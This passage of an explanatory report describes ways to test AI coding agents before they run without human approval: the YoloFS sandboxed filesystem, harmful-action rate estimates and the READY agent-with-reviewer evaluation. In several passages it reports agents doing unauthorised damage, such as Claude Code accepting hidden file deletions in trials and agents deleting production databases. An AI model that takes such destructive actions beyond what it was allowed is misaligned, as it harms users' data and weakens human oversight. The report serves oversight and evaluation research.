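Logs and reviewers still provide evidence only about an agent that worked under supervision. To see what it does alone, a team has to let it run alone, preferably somewhere it can't do lasting damage. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that makes this possible on a developer's own files.

When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS puts the change in a separate store and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees the files as if the change had been made, so its later commands work as usual. At the end, the user reviews a list of files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes. The agent can't commit its own changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so it can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong.

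Nobody can undo the leak of a secret, so YoloFS can pause a command that tries to read a protected file and ask the user first. The prompt names the file instead of the command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses the read.

Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent saw the deletion but treated it as normal.

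On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and it needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. A program approved every prompt, so this result shows that YoloFS prompts the user less often, but not whether people answer its prompts better. The 11 damaging tasks were also small, with projects of 10 to 41 lines, and they can't show how often real commands have hidden effects.

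If the agent will keep working inside YoloFS after such a trial, the team can count damage that the agent notices and undoes as avoided. If it will work on ordinary files, the team should count all 11 damaging commands as harmful, because the agent noticed most of them only after YoloFS showed it what had changed. YoloFS keeps a record of undone changes, so the team can still find them. The agent may also take more risks in YoloFS, where it can undo mistakes, than it would elsewhere.

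YoloFS doesn't cover databases, cloud services or messages to other people, so it could not have restored the databases that Replit's and PocketOS's agents deleted. For those systems, a team needs to run the trial on a disposable copy, and the trial becomes less realistic the more the copy differs from the original.

### Whether benchmarks already answer the question

Zhong and colleagues confirm that existing agent benchmarks bypass approval prompts, so these trials may seem unnecessary. Benchmark runs are useful evidence of whether an agent can finish a task, and an agent that does unauthorised damage in them will probably do some elsewhere.

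A benchmark run without damage is much weaker evidence, because benchmarks seldom contain live credentials or real data for an agent to misuse. If the score depends only on whether the final code passes its tests, an agent might also delete an unrelated folder without losing points.

A team can fill part of this gap by adding realistic temptations to its own trial. It could leave a fake access token in a configuration file and have a stand-in service record any attempt to use it. It could also include files that only a careless clean-up would delete. The tasks should come from the work the agent will do alone, in roughly the same proportions.

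### Reaching 3,000 harmless actions

Suppose a team wants to show that p is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, this takes about 3,000 harmless unsupervised actions. The team has a clean record of 10,000 supervised actions. It logged any damage and the approvers' answers to 50 planted requests, but didn't save the other refusals. At a catch rate of 80%, the record's effective exposure is 2,000 actions, so the team needs another 1,000 harmless actions from a trial.

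That is the best case, because the plants leave the catch rate uncertain and the old record may not match the new work.

| Assumption about the old record | Unsupervised actions it is worth | Harmless trial actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate 80%, same agent and tasks | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate 89%, same agent and tasks | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| New model or different tasks | 0 | 3,000 |

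The zero in the last row is strict, because a record from the previous model is probably still informative. But nobody knows how many actions that record should count as, so a team that needs a defensible limit should leave it out. If the agent takes one harmful action during the trial, the total needed rises from 3,000 actions to about 4,700. If errors cluster in sessions, the team needs even more actions, spread over many sessions.

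A team that has logged its refusals has to include them when estimating p, the chance that a proposed action is harmful. If the log contains 8 harmful refusals and reviewers caught 80% of harmful proposals, the best estimate of p is already 0.1%. At that rate, an agent would make about three harmful proposals in 3,000 actions and have only a 5% chance of making none.

### Removing approval by type of action

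The same 8 refusals may look different once the team splits them by type of action. In this invented breakdown, the catch rate is 80% for each type.

| Type of action | Prompts | Harmful refusals | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to files in the repository | 6,000 | 0 | at most about 0.06% |
| Commands inside a container | 3,000 | 2 | 0.08% |
| Production changes and deletions elsewhere | 1,000 | 6 | 0.75% |

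The overall rate is 0.1%, but the rate for the actions that can do the most damage is more than seven times as high. The team could stop requiring approval for edits first, because it can reverse a bad one. It could then do the same for commands in the container, provided the container holds no real credentials. About 2.5 of the next 3,000 commands would be harmful, and the team could rebuild the container after each harmful one.

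A human should still approve production changes. With approval, about 1.5 harmful actions would run per 1,000 proposed. Without it, about 7.5 would, and replaying the refused actions might show that each one leads to further errors. If the log covers a year, the approver would see about four prompts per working day, few enough to investigate each one.

The team should test that it can reverse an action before relying on its ability to do so. Git doesn't save files that the user has told it to ignore, which often include configuration files with passwords, and an agent can delete Git's own history. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS partly for these reasons.

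Once approval ends, the log no longer contains refusals, so harmful actions show up only if somebody looks for them. The team should still have people check a random sample of actions, and should decide beforehand how many harmful ones it will take to reinstate approval.

### Qualifying an agent together with its reviewer

Teams that plan to keep some human review can instead test the agent and reviewer as one system. In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Scale AI, published a method for this, the READY evaluation mentioned earlier. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. For each case, the system gave a verdict and a confidence score on a question about a patient's record, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan.

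READY accepts verdicts above a chosen confidence and sends the rest to a person. If the share accepted is s, accepted verdicts are right with probability a, and the reviewer gets the others right with probability h, then

reliability = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to choose the confidence threshold that needed the least review, while aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for luck. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound reached the target, which was 76% in the main comparison.

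The earlier comparison was between GPT-5.4, running in Codex, which needed 39.2% review, and Claude Sonnet 5, running in Claude Code, which needed 29.6%. Without review, they got 72.8% and 72.5% of verdicts right, respectively. Sonnet 5's confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so more of the review went to cases that needed it. GLM-5.2 got 76.2% right in the test with 10.9% review, narrowly beating the target, but it failed to qualify because its lower bound was only 72.5%.

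These percentages depend on an assumption about the reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a person would get 90% of the referred cases right, and no clinicians reviewed any in the test. They repeated the calculation with other values:

| Assumed reviewer success | Review needed by GPT-5.4 | Review needed by Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

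GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equal with a perfect reviewer, but GPT-5.4 needs far more review when the reviewer is weaker. The assumption about reviewers may also be optimistic, because the cases a system is unsure about are probably harder for people too. A team that uses READY should measure its reviewers on the cases they will receive.

For coding agents, the method suits reviews of finished work, such as a pull request or the changes waiting in YoloFS. Saved runs aren't enough for permission prompts, so the team has to run or simulate the agent with each approval rule it is considering. A test of this size also can't show that destructive commands meet the 0.1% failure target, because even 375 cases without a failure would leave a possible failure rate of 0.8%.

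READY also has rules for when a result expires. If only the assumption about the reviewer changes, the team can recalculate from the saved runs. If the model, harness, tools or mix of tasks changes materially, the team has to run the agent again.
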